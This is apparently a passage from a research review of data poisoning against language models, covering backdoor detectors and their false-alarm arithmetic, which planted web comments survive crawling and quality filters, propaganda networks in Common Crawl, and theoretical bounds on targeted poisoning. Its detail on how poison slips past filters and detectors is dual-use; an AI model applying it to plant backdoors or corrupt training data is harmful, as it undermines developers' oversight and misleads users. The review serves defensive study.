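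If planted triggers are usually stronger than natural ones, a defender could set a threshold between them, but an attacker may settle for a weaker backdoor. Reese and colleagues took four detectors that had scored perfectly on large language models and tested them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. The worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, most detectors lost very little accuracy on weaker backdoors.

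Trigger inversion is also difficult with language models because many different inputs can cause the same bad behaviour. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested three search methods on poisoned models, and none recovered the planted trigger. They converged on generic strings that also made the model misbehave. Ranking candidate strings by their effect did find the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but this only works if the defender's list already includes the trigger.

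A developer who wants to know whether someone has attacked the corpus needs to tell planted backdoors from natural ones. The distinction matters less to a developer who only wants a safe model, because they can try to fix both kinds. Chen and colleagues found that retraining a model to unlearn a natural backdoor worked well once they had located it.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes will mostly flag innocent documents when poison is very rare. Suppose a filter catches 99% of planted documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In the running example of a billion documents with 250 planted, it catches about 248 and raises about ten million false alarms. The planted share of everything it flags is

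248 / (248 + 10,000,000) ≈ 1 / 40,000.

A flagged document is 99 times more likely to be planted than a random one, but a random one has only a one-in-four-million chance of being planted. At a minute per document, one person would need about 83 years of full-time work to read all the flagged ones.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in four million for half of the flagged documents to be planted. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, a tester would have to run the filter on about 12 million documents known to be clean and get no false alarms.

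Combining filters would help if their mistakes were independent. Two filters as good as the first would both flag 245 planted documents and 100,000 clean ones, and four would all flag 240 planted documents and about ten clean ones. But real filters share many of their mistakes, because they all flag unusual pages such as poetry or garbled tables.

But the developer could delete the flagged documents without reading them. That would remove 1% of the corpus and leave two or three planted documents, probably too few for a backdoor. A filter can therefore be a good defence even if it is useless as evidence of an attack, as long as the documents it wrongly flags aren't mainly about subjects with few documents.

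The filter is also more useful when the defender knows which drug to check. Among the 650 documents about that drug, it would flag about 248 of the planted ones and only four of the other 400. But 150 of those 400 make the same false claim by accident. If the filter can't distinguish them from the planted ones, it flags about 400 documents, of which 62% are planted. The ordinary errors then provide some cover, though much less than ten million false alarms would.

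### Detectors tested on recent models

The filter in the example is better than most real ones. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for the captioned pictures used to train models that handle both images and text. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it caught an average of 98.4% of the planted examples and flagged 5.4% of the clean ones. Three other filters caught between 7% and 47% of the planted examples.

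Zhao and colleagues built a filter for fine-tuning data, the smaller datasets used in later stages of training. It examines how each example would change the model and flags those whose effect is unusually spread out. In tests on Meta's Llama 2 language model with 10% of the data poisoned, it caught every planted example and reduced the attack success rate to zero. Its published scores on WebQA imply that it also flagged 8–10% of the clean examples. An older filter, CUBE, also caught every planted example but flagged more than 20% of the clean ones. Another filter, GraCeFul, seems to have flagged almost no clean examples but missed about 11% of the planted ones.

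Simpler filters did much worse in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which concerns poison in training data meant to improve a model's test scores. One filter flagged text with high perplexity, which is text that a language model predicts poorly. With false alarms limited to 5%, it caught 2.8% of the planted examples in one dataset, fewer than flagging 5% of the data at random would have caught.

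The table applies these rates to 250 planted documents in a billion. The filters were tested on far more poison and on different kinds of data, so the last column doesn't predict how they would perform on a web corpus.

| Filter | Planted examples caught | Clean examples flagged | Planted share of flagged documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 99% | 1% | 1 in 40,000 |
| *TraceGuard* | 98.4% | 5.4% | 1 in 220,000 |
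| Zhao and colleagues, WebQA | 100% | 8–10% | about 1 in 350,000 |
| CUBE, WebQA | 100% | 20–23% | about 1 in 850,000 |
| Perplexity | 2.8% | up to 5% | about 1 in 7 million |

The perplexity filter failed because the planted examples were more predictable than the clean ones. A second filter in the same study flagged examples that a partly trained model still got wrong. Its AUROC was between 0 and 0.03, which means it ranked the examples almost perfectly but in reverse. A defender who had looked for unusually easy examples would have found nearly all of the poison. In a web corpus, however, that search would also flag licences and other boilerplate, which are abundant and easy to predict.

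Any filter that looks for oddities has difficulty catching poison that reads like ordinary text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors on fine-tuning data whose planted examples resembled ordinary ones. Most versions of the detectors found none of the planted examples, and the best missed most of them.

A high detection score doesn't guarantee a safe model either. When Dey and Islam compared two filters on the attack that made a model classify dogs as cats, the filter with the higher AUROC left the attack 2.6 times as successful after retraining as the other did. Which examples a filter misses can matter more than how many it catches, so a defender should judge a filter by the model trained on the filtered data.

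Testing the finished model avoids the worst of the base-rate problem, because there is one model to check rather than a billion documents. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit meant to identify the task an attacker has targeted. Among 108 poisoned Llama models, it identified the right task in 56 cases and a wrong task in 1. Among 108 poisoned Qwen models, it identified the right task in 61 cases and a wrong task in 20. About half of the attacks in each group had worked well. The audit also flagged one of 30 clean models in one set and one or two of 48 in another.

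But false-alarm rates for models depend on what the tester counts as normal, just as they do for documents. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that inspects a model's weights. The researchers measured its false-alarm rate on models that were all trained with the same settings. When they tried six clean models, some trained with other settings, the detector flagged two, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the measurements removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test.

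Auditing the model also guards against poison that no filter catches. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that some poisoned fine-tuning data remained effective after all 11 data-level defences tested. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues) showed that a model can learn a planted behaviour that never appears in its training data.

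## What crawling and filtering remove

Most of the filters between a web page and a training corpus are designed to remove junk, so they catch poison only when it looks like junk.

### From web page to corpus

Suppose someone has posted a false page about the obscure drug from the running example. A crawler first has to download it. Common Crawl saves a page's raw code without running its scripts, as Graf and colleagues explain, so it misses any text the scripts load. Many site owners also block crawlers.

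Blocking crawlers can make a corpus less reliable if careful publishers do it more than careless ones. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examines FineWeb pages from state media, meaning outlets that governments own, fund or heavily influence, such as the BBC and Russia's RT. Among the English pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The paper attributes the latest jump to independent outlets starting to block crawlers. The 93% is based on 2025 ratings, which class Voice of America as controlled; with 2022 ratings, it is 82%. State media supplied only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, so the shift hardly affects the corpus as a whole. In Uyghur, however, they supplied 17.8% of pages, and more than half of those came from controlled outlets.

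Once a crawler has the page, extraction software strips out menus and code and keeps the main text. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a corpus of German academic websites, reports that 58% of 1.88 billion captured pages dropped out because extraction failed or left too little text.

The Olmo 3 pipeline then uses rules to remove pages from known spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, and pages full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases. A language classifier removes anything that doesn't look like English. If the false page about the drug is ordinary English prose, it passes all of these filters.

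Deduplication removes exact copies, then near-copies, then long passages that recur across documents. It would catch the drug page if someone had posted the same text on a hundred sites, but it would also catch an honest mistake copied as often. Pages that make the same claim in different words all remain.

Finally, a quality classifier scores the page by its resemblance to good examples, which for Ettinger and colleagues included chatbot conversations and explanations from a Reddit forum. The score also affects how often a page appears in training. In one of their examples, they discard the lowest-scoring 40% of a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times. A well-written false page could therefore appear several times, so the number of planted pages can understate the model's exposure to them.

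None of these stages checks whether a claim is true or why someone made it. If a scammer wrote the drug page to deceive patients and an attacker wrote an identical one to deceive a model, both would get the same score. Among benign errors, filtering probably removes much of the garbling and spam but leaves fluent false statements, which look the most like planted text.

Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, describe an exception. To keep Russian state propaganda out of a model for 34 European languages, they blocked web domains linked to it. They still found propaganda in the remaining text, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and discarded the topics related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, presumably including many accurate ones, because filtering by source and topic can't distinguish propaganda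 from honest reporting on the same subject.

### Text that is wrong on purpose

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether standard pipelines remove deliberate errors. They collected 2,000 documents from Poison Fountain, a project that tries to sabotage AI models with bad data. Three people checked a sample of 322 and found that 68% contained at least one defect, such as an invented fact or broken logic.

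The researchers then ran the documents through four filtering pipelines. The code pipeline, from the open model StarCoder2, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. In the checked sample, 66.5% of code documents were defective before filtering and 65.2% afterward, so filtering barely changed the error rate.

Results for prose varied much more. The table shows the share of each kind of text that passed.

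| Text | FineWeb pipeline | C4 pipeline | DCLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed FineWeb and C4 at higher rates than the unfiltered pages, only 28.1% of which were in English. If the pipelines rejected all the non-English pages, FineWeb passed about 31% of the English ones and C4 about 54%. FineWeb would then have removed a larger share of the poison than of ordinary English text, because of the poison's format. Most of the poison resembles technical documentation, and the rule that removed most of it removed genuine documentation at an even higher rate. The DCLM pipeline rejected almost everything, including nearly 99% of a sample from FineWeb, so its low pass rate for the poison is weak evidence that it recognises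 poison.

When Zhang and colleagues used DCLM's quality classifier by itself, it rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. They also compared data from three published poisoning attacks with clean versions of the same documents, and the pass rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. They didn't train any models, so they didn't measure how much harm the surviving errors would do.

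### How many planted comments would survive

Outsiders can also add text to pages they don't own, for example by commenting on them. Graf and colleagues developed a method called HalfLife to estimate how much of this text would reach a corpus. They sampled 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and estimated three probabilities:

- 3.4% of the pages had comments.
- 71.9% of planted comments on those pages survived text extraction.
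- 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the Olmo 3 filters.

Multiplying these gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who picked pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 into the corpus, although most of those pages would have no comment section.

The 5.5% is the combined result of several filters. The rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of the rest. Deduplication made no difference. About 12% of these pages passed both the rules and the language filter, not far below the 15% of all documents that passed when Ettinger and colleagues built the Olmo 3 corpus.

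The filters kept 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. If 1% of the pages with comments contained planted ones before filtering, about 0.8% would afterwards. The filters greatly reduce the number of planted comments but barely change their share, because they discard ordinary comments almost as often. The smaller number still helps the defender if an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents, as Souly and colleagues found.

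Ordinary web comments are often badly written, which gives planted ones cover. A filter that keeps pages with ordinary comments will also keep many with planted ones. The wording of the planted text also seems to matter little. When Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the text in response to the filters' results, it was not significantly more likely to survive filtering. One likely reason is that the filters score whole pages, and a comment is usually a small part of a page.

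Graf and colleagues found no text ads in more than a million advertising slots on stored pages, because ad content loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts and still found no advertiser's words in the page text.

The 0.13% estimate is probably too high for real comments. Graf and colleagues only simulated the injections, by replacing comments in stored copies of pages, because posting on real websites could have caused harm. The estimate therefore does not account for spam filters and moderators. It also includes every page with comments, though a related count found that fewer than a quarter of such pages let people post without an account. The estimate covers a single pipeline, so the result could be quite different for another developer.

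A developer could leave comments out. *RefinedGAW* does this during text extraction, which also removes useful discussions. Graf and colleagues suggest less drastic options, such as filtering comments separately from the rest of the page or flagging pages where new comments have appeared since the last crawl. Website owners could help by requiring accounts and limiting how often people can post.

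### Rewriting pages before training

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters, with a prompt that asked for Wikipedia-style English. Planted strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and planted text that repeated an instruction word for word survived in 1.0%. But planted claims that one company was better than its rival survived in 65.3%.

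Rewriting is supposed to change a document's wording and keep its meaning, so it should be a good defence against a backdoor whose trigger is an odd string. In a test with harmful answers attached to a trigger, the trigger survived rewriting in 6.7% of documents and the harmful content in 70%. Rewriting is a much weaker defence against false claims. Among benign errors, it probably cleans up scattered garbling but preserves shared misconceptions.

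Having a model write new documents, instead of rephrasing existing ones, can add errors. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) estimated from samples of 10,000 documents that 1.81% of real documents contained a factual error, compared with 15.09% of synthetic documents from a smaller run and 8.65% from a larger one. The 1.81% figure is a rare direct estimate of factual error in pretraining text, and it is close to the 1% in the running example. But about a third of the documents made no claims that could be judged true or false, and an audit like this can miss errors in the rest.

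### The practical threat since 2023

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could realistically poison ten popular image datasets. For two of the datasets, they calculated that controlling 0.01% of either would have cost $60.

The datasets were vulnerable because they were lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the curator has checked it. Carlini and colleagues found a related problem with snapshots of sites anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. A snapshot can preserve vandalism that editors reverse minutes later.

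For the lists, they proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of each item, a short code that lets anyone who downloads the item check that it hasn't changed. For the snapshots, they proposed collecting pages in a random order or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them. Six of the ten datasets adopted the hashes. The researchers also added support for hashes to the most popular download tool and told Wikipedia about the weakness in its snapshots.

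Hash checks also reject harmless changes, such as resizing an image. They can't help if the poison was already there when the curator collected the data, as a planted comment would be.

### Attempts to influence training data

Since 2023, researchers have found several apparent attempts to influence training data. The best known is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed aimed more at chatbots than human readers.

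*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found that Common Crawl held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That is a tiny share of an archive that adds about two billion pages in a typical crawl, but it could be a large share of the pages on a narrow topic. DFRLab didn't measure how many of the Pravda pages would pass a developer's filters.

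Opponents of AI have acted more openly, through projects such as Poison Fountain. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl for output from Poison Fountain and similar tools. In crawls from the first half of 2026, they found 564 different documents from three websites.

Only 14 of these came from Poison Fountain. The rest came from crawler tarpits, software that generates endless linked pages, mainly to tie up crawlers. The total excludes sites that nobody had disclosed on Reddit, including two from which Common Crawl had stored another 4,353 documents. Even so, there is little sign that these projects have reached training data on a large scale. When Zhang and colleagues scanned 443 million FineWeb documents from two 2025 crawls, they found one tarpit page. The page was nonsense, but FineWeb's language filter checks only whether text is in English, and it classified the page as English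 with 98.5% confidence.

### Effects on trained models and on live answers

A chatbot can repeat a false claim because it learned the claim in training or because it just found it in a web search. Only the first involves poisoned training data, though news reports often treat the two as the same problem.

The evidence that Russian propaganda reaches training data is strongest for ordinary state media. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the opening of a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites, so being in Common Crawl is evidently not enough for a model to reproduce a text.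 The test couldn't show whether the Pravda network's pages reach training data, because the model's data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of them.

Memorising an article doesn't necessarily change a model's other answers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested for a broader effect. The researchers compared the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus, with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. Long passages matched these articles in 1.64% of the documents, and in 3–24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of the copies.

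Waight and colleagues then gave a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, extra training on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. The experiment may exaggerate the effect in normal pretraining, where the same articles would be scattered through the corpus instead of concentrated at the end. Commercial models also completed 3–10% of phrases distinctive of state media, which suggests that their training data included those phrases.

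Waight and colleagues believe this influence has so far been unintentional. If so, the text is part of the benign background, however slanted, and the best evidence that web text can shift a model's politics comes from material that nobody planted for that purpose.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots that can search the web repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises that report for using obscure prompts and for counting some answers that had identified the claims as disinformation. Its own test of four chatbots in April 2025 found that 21 of 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

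Nearly all of those citations appeared in answers to narrow questions with little reliable coverage. The researchers therefore blame gaps in the information available to search engines more than successful manipulation of the models, although their test was small and couldn't rule out other causes. A search engine with little else to offer can return a planted page even if the model has never trained on it. Li and colleagues found that just giving models a country's state media as input shifted their answers on territorial disputes towards that country's claims.

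Developers can block a bad search source, but DFRLab argues that once a model has learned from it, the only fix is to retrain the model from scratch.

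## How background error changes the power of a targeted attack

Suppose 1,000 documents answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether two drugs are safe to take together, and a learner adopts the majority answer. If all 1,000 are right, an attacker who can only add documents needs 1,001 to make the wrong answer the majority. If 1% are wrong, there are 990 right documents and 10 wrong ones, so the attacker needs 981. If 45% are wrong, the split is 550 to 450 and the attacker needs only 101.

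Each error reduces the number of documents the attacker needs by two, because it takes a vote from the right answer and gives one to the wrong answer. An error rate of 1% therefore reduces the number needed by 2%, which hardly matters, while a rate of 45% reduces it by 90%.

The errors also have to match the attacker's answer. If the question is what dose to take and the 450 wrong documents all give different doses, the attacker needs 551 documents to make the attacker's dose the most common one. Scattered errors still help by displacing right answers, but much less than a shared misconception does.

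In the running example, 150 of the 400 documents about an obscure drug already make the attacker's false claim by accident. The other 250 are correct, so the attacker needs only 101 planted documents to create a false majority. If all 400 were correct, the attacker would need 401, and their 250 planted documents would not be enough. Using the corpus-wide error rate of 1% would give an estimate of 393, which is far too high for this drug.

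### The best possible defence against a targeted attack

Most learners do something more complicated than count votes. Learning theorists have worked out how well any learner could do in a model called instance-targeted poisoning, which has five steps:

1. The adversary picks a distribution of examples, each with an input and a label of 0 or 1.
2. A training set of n examples and one extra example, the target, come from this distribution as independent random draws.
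3. The adversary sees the training set and the target, and replaces up to a share η of the training examples. This share is the poisoning budget.
4. The learner trains on the altered data without knowing the target.
5. The learner fails if it predicts the wrong label for the target.

The learner's error is the probability that it fails. Letting the adversary choose the data distribution models the worst case, since a real attacker can't choose the distribution of data on the web.

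The effect of background error on a targeted attack depends on how flexible the learner's rules are. Theorists measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if the number is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but they can't label 3 "yes" and 5 "no". A learner that can memorise a separate answer to each of 100 unrelated questions has a VC dimension of at least 100.

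In the realizable case, where some available rule fits the clean data perfectly, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that the lowest achievable error is of order dη. In the agnostic case, no rule has to fit perfectly, so there can be background error. For this case, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the lowest achievable excess error, measured against the best rule on clean data, is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. If d is 1 and the adversary controls one example in 10,000, the two errors are about 0.0001 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

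The constants are too loose to confirm that hundredfold gap. The proofs place the realizable error between dη/32 and 42dη, which in this case is between 0.000003 and 0.0042. The agnostic excess is at least √(dη)/36, or 0.0003. Its proved upper limit is 3.7, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. The two ranges stop overlapping only when dη is below about 4 in ten million.

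The formulas are more informative about how fast the damage shrinks as poison is removed. To cut the error to a tenth, a defender has to cut the poison to a tenth if the data is perfectly consistent, and to a hundredth in the worst agnostic case.

### The poisoned coin

The agnostic rate covers every level of background error, but its proof shows which levels are dangerous. The proof uses a game that Hanneke and colleagues introduced, in which the learner sees n flips of a biased coin and predicts one more. Heads might stand for a document that calls the drug combination safe, and tails for one that calls it dangerous. The adversary knows the extra flip in advance and can change a share η of the n flips the learner sees.

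The argument of Chornomaz and colleagues runs roughly as follows when η is 0.0001:

1. Let F(p) be the learner's chance of predicting heads after seeing unaltered flips of a coin that lands heads with probability p.
2. For a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, predicting tails is wrong two percentage points more often than predicting heads. If the learner's excess error on unaltered flips is at most half a point, it must predict heads at least 75% of the time, so F(0.51) is at least 0.75. By the same reasoning, F(0.49) is at most 0.25. A learner with a larger excess error is already doing badly without an attack.
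3. F therefore rises by at least 0.5 between 49% and 51%. Divide that range into 100 steps of 0.02 percentage points. In at least one step, F rises by 0.005 or more.
4. The adversary picks the coin in the middle of that step. If the extra flip is heads, they change 0.01% of the flips to tails, so the data look as if they came from the bottom of the step. If it is tails, they make the data look as if they came from the top.
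5. The learner is now slightly less likely to predict heads when heads is right, and slightly more likely when it is wrong. Its excess error is at least half of the rise in F, or 0.25 percentage points.

For other budgets, the same steps give an excess of about √η/4. The full proof gives a smaller excess, √η/36, partly because it allows for chance variation in how many flips the adversary has to change. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem, since for any learner there is a single distribution on which the excess is this large at infinitely many sample sizes.

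The whole attack takes place while the share of heads is between 49% and 51%. A sensible learner switches its answer from tails to heads somewhere in that range, and the adversary exploits the switch. Outside that range, changing the share by a hundredth of a percentage point doesn't affect the learner's answer. If 99% of the flips were heads, the adversary would have to change 49% of all flips to produce an even split.

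With d separate coins, each accounts for 1/d of the training data. The adversary knows which coin the learner must predict and uses the whole budget on it, so the poison rate for that coin is dη and the excess error is of order √(dη). In the proof, the coins' biases are random, so the learner can't use one coin to learn about another. With 100 coins and the same budget, the poison rate for the target is 1% and the dangerous range extends roughly ten percentage points either side of an even split, ignoring constants.

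Perfectly consistent data are vulnerable where inputs are rare. In their proof for the realizable case, Hanneke and colleagues use inputs that each make up only η/2 of the data. The adversary can usually replace every example of such an input, and because the labels are independent, the rest of the data give no evidence of the right answer. A fact is therefore vulnerable if few documents mention it. With background error, a fact is also vulnerable if the documents that mention it are almost evenly divided.

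### Why the learner has to randomise

Only learners that make some random choices can achieve the √(dη) rate. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an adversary can make any deterministic learner, one that always gives the same answer to the same data, fail the coin game almost every time.

The proof starts with a coin that always lands tails and one that always lands heads. The learner must predict each correctly, or it fails even without an attack. As the coin's bias shifts from tails to heads, the learner's chance of predicting heads changes smoothly, so for some coin it is exactly one half. The learner then predicts heads on half of that coin's sequences, weighted by probability, and tails on the other half. A theorem by Michel Talagrand shows that almost every sequence can be turned into one that produces the opposite prediction by changing a small share of its flips. For a million flips,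 changing about 3,800 (0.38%) is nearly always enough to reverse the prediction. For a billion, the share falls to about 0.015%.

For example, when a million fair coin flips decide a majority vote, the lead is usually small enough that an adversary can reverse it by changing a few hundred flips.

Chornomaz and colleagues describe a simple remedy for the coin game. The learner picks about 1/η flips at random and goes with the majority. When η is 0.0001, that means 10,000 flips, of which the adversary has changed one on average. The winning side usually leads by dozens, so a single changed flip alters the result only about 1% of the time. The sample is also large enough to show which side is more common unless the coin is within about a percentage point of fair, and in that case a wrong guess does little harm.

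This remedy doesn't work for every class of rules, because some learners change their answer after a few changes to a small sample. The general method is to choose a rule at random, with a probability proportional to

e^(−λ × the rule's error on the training data),

where λ controls how strongly the learner prefers accurate rules. Changing a share η of the data changes each rule's error by at most η, and so changes its probability by a factor of at most e^(2λη). The method comes from differential privacy.

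The learner doesn't need to keep its random choices secret. Once those choices are fixed, the learner is deterministic and would fail on some coin. But the adversary has to choose the coin before the learner makes its random choices, so it is unlikely to have chosen that one.

### Between clean data and an even split

Real background error usually lies between the two cases, with a few per cent of the documents wrong. Massart noise is the natural model because it keeps the error rate on every input below one half. No one seems to have published a rate for the best learner against targeted poisoning under Massart noise, but a simple learner gives a good idea of what it would be.

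Suppose the learner keeps a separate count for each fact and reports the majority. If a share p of the documents on a fact are wrong and all agree with the attacker, m planted documents can produce a tie on any fact that has up to

m / (1 − 2p)

documents already. The table applies this to 250 planted documents.

| Share of existing documents that are wrong | Largest fact that 250 additions can bring to a tie |
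|---|---|
| 0% | 250 documents |
| 1% | 255 |
| 10% | 312 |
| 25% | 500 |
| 45% | 2,500 |
| 49% | 12,500 |

For this learner, background error at rate p multiplies the realizable rate by about 1/(1 − 2p), ignoring chance variation, so at low error rates the damage stays close to dη and well below √(dη). An error rate of 1% puts almost no additional facts at risk, and a rate of 25% only doubles the size of the largest vulnerable fact. That size grows quickly only as the error rate approaches 50%.

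A result from Hanneke and colleagues also suggests that low background error does limited harm. They found a deterministic learner whose error under attack is at most a constant multiple of the best rule's error on clean data, plus a term of order dη. The constant in their proof is at least six, so 1% background error could become 6% or more, but not close to 100%. They showed that no deterministic learner can guarantee a multiple below two.

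Even splits matter for untargeted attacks too. Blanc explains the known limit for deterministic learners with two rules that disagree about only one input, which makes up 2η of the data. An adversary with a budget of η can relabel half of that input's examples, so that its labels split evenly. A learner that must commit to one answer is then wrong on all 2η in the worst case, while a learner that guesses at random is wrong on half as much. The even split takes the adversary's entire budget. If 45% of the labels were already wrong, the same budget would produce an even split on an input ten times as common.

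Experiments on simple models confirm that the overall error rate is a poor guide to vulnerability. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added 3% poison to several standard datasets and trained linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. On Enron, a set of emails used to train spam filters, the error rose by more than 30 percentage points, and it rose by a similar amount after the researchers removed the 3% of emails closest to the boundary, which are the hardest to classify. On two pairs of handwritten digits, the error rose by less than four points.

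Suya and colleagues conclude that a model's initial error doesn't indicate how vulnerable it is. A dataset is safer when its classes are far apart and vary little internally, and when there are tight limits on what an attacker can insert. The attacks in their study were indiscriminate, so they are only indirect evidence about targeted ones, but a wide gap between classes protects in much the same way as a lopsided vote.

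Vulnerability also varies between individual targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that the usual average success rate hides how much harder some targets are to attack than others. For linear classifiers, *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) shows how to calculate upper and lower bounds on how many labels an attacker would have to change to alter the prediction for a chosen input.

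### A fixed number of planted documents

As a corpus grows, an attacker's 250 planted documents become a smaller share of it. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) proved for the realizable case that if the number of altered examples grows more slowly than the dataset, any class of rules that is learnable without an attack remains learnable under attack. If the number grows in proportion to the dataset, an adversary can defeat learning for some classes, such as linear classifiers.

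Under the later rates, the threat from a fixed number of poisoned documents should shrink as the corpus grows. If the corpus becomes ten times larger and d stays the same, the achievable error falls to about a tenth of its previous value in the realizable case and about a third in the worst agnostic case.

The theorem concerns targets drawn at random from the clean data, which almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so it is compatible with the experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which a near-constant number of documents planted a backdoor however large the corpus was. As the corpus grows, 250 poisoned documents can corrupt a smaller share of ordinary inputs, but they are still the only documents that contain the trigger. A backdoor can therefore work every time while adding almost nothing to the error that the theorem limits.

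### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The VC dimension describes a whole class of rules, so it is the same for easy and hard questions. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a separate limit on tolerable poisoning for each question. Let n be the smallest number of clean documents that some learner needs to reliably find the most likely answer. They conjectured that no defence trained on N documents can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. By adding and removing that many documents, an adversary could reduce any learner to guessing.

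The obscure drug is mentioned in 400 of a billion documents, so a learner has to draw about 2.5 million at random to expect to find one that mentions it. N/n is then 400, which is plausible because an adversary who could alter 400 documents could replace everything the corpus contains about the drug.

Wang and colleagues analyse three kinds of problem:

- In the first, the learner can already sort inputs into k groups and only has to find out which name belongs to which group. It needs about k examples, and an adversary can defeat it by altering about N/k.
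- The second consists of m unrelated facts, which the learner can only memorise. It needs about m examples and can tolerate about N/m poisoned ones.
- In the third, each of k classes forms a bell curve in many dimensions. Both limits depend on k and on how much closer the target is to the centre of its own class than to the next one.

The general argument starts from two possible distributions of documents that call for different answers and are a total variation distance δ apart. A single document distinguishes them with a probability of at most δ, so the learner needs at least about 1/δ documents. An adversary can make N documents from one distribution look exactly like N documents from the other by changing δN of them on average. If the number the learner needs, n, is about 1/δ, then changing about N/n documents on average is enough.

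Some experimental evidence supports a link between data efficiency and robustness. Wang and colleagues used altered copies of training pictures to help small image classifiers learn from less data. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers reached the same accuracy with about half as many pictures, and a defence that combined their votes could provably withstand about twice as much poison.

Benign error raises n, so the conjecture implies that it lowers tolerance to poisoning. Garbled documents fit this prediction well. If software has garbled 1% of the documents about a fact, the learner must draw about 1% more documents to find a readable one, and the attacker needs about 1% fewer poisoned documents to outvote the readable ones.

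Wrong answers fit less well. The table compares N/n with the number of additions that a majority vote can reliably withstand, meaning 90% of the time, for a hypothetical yes-or-no question that a million documents answer.

| Share wrong | Documents needed (n) | N/n | Additions a majority can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1,000,000 | 980,000 |
| 25% | 7 | 143,000 | 500,000 |
| 45% | about 160 | about 6,000 | 100,000 |
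| 49% | about 4,100 | about 240 | 20,000 |

When the share of wrong documents rises from 1% to 45%, N/n falls by a factor of about 160, but the true tolerance falls only about tenfold. The two falls differ because 1/δ is only a lower limit on n. With noisy answers, the learner also has to average out chance variation, so the number of documents it needs grows with the square of 1/δ, while the number the adversary must change shrinks only in proportion to δ. The conjecture is therefore right about the direction of the change but seems not to hold as stated for noisy data, where a good learner can be much more robust than N/n implies.

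Suya and colleagues raise two other problems. First, n is usually unknown for a real task. Second, the conjecture covers attackers who can delete data as well as add it, so it can be too pessimistic about indiscriminate attackers who can only add data.

### What does not carry over to language models

A majority vote changes its answer all at once, but a language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations. Suppose a model reproduced the proportions in its data exactly, and an attacker added 101 false documents to the 1,000 about the two drugs. The model's chance of giving the false answer would rise from 0% to 9.2% if none of the original documents were wrong, and from 45% to 50% if 45% of them were. The planted documents would have a smaller effect in the data with more errors, the opposite of what happens with a vote.

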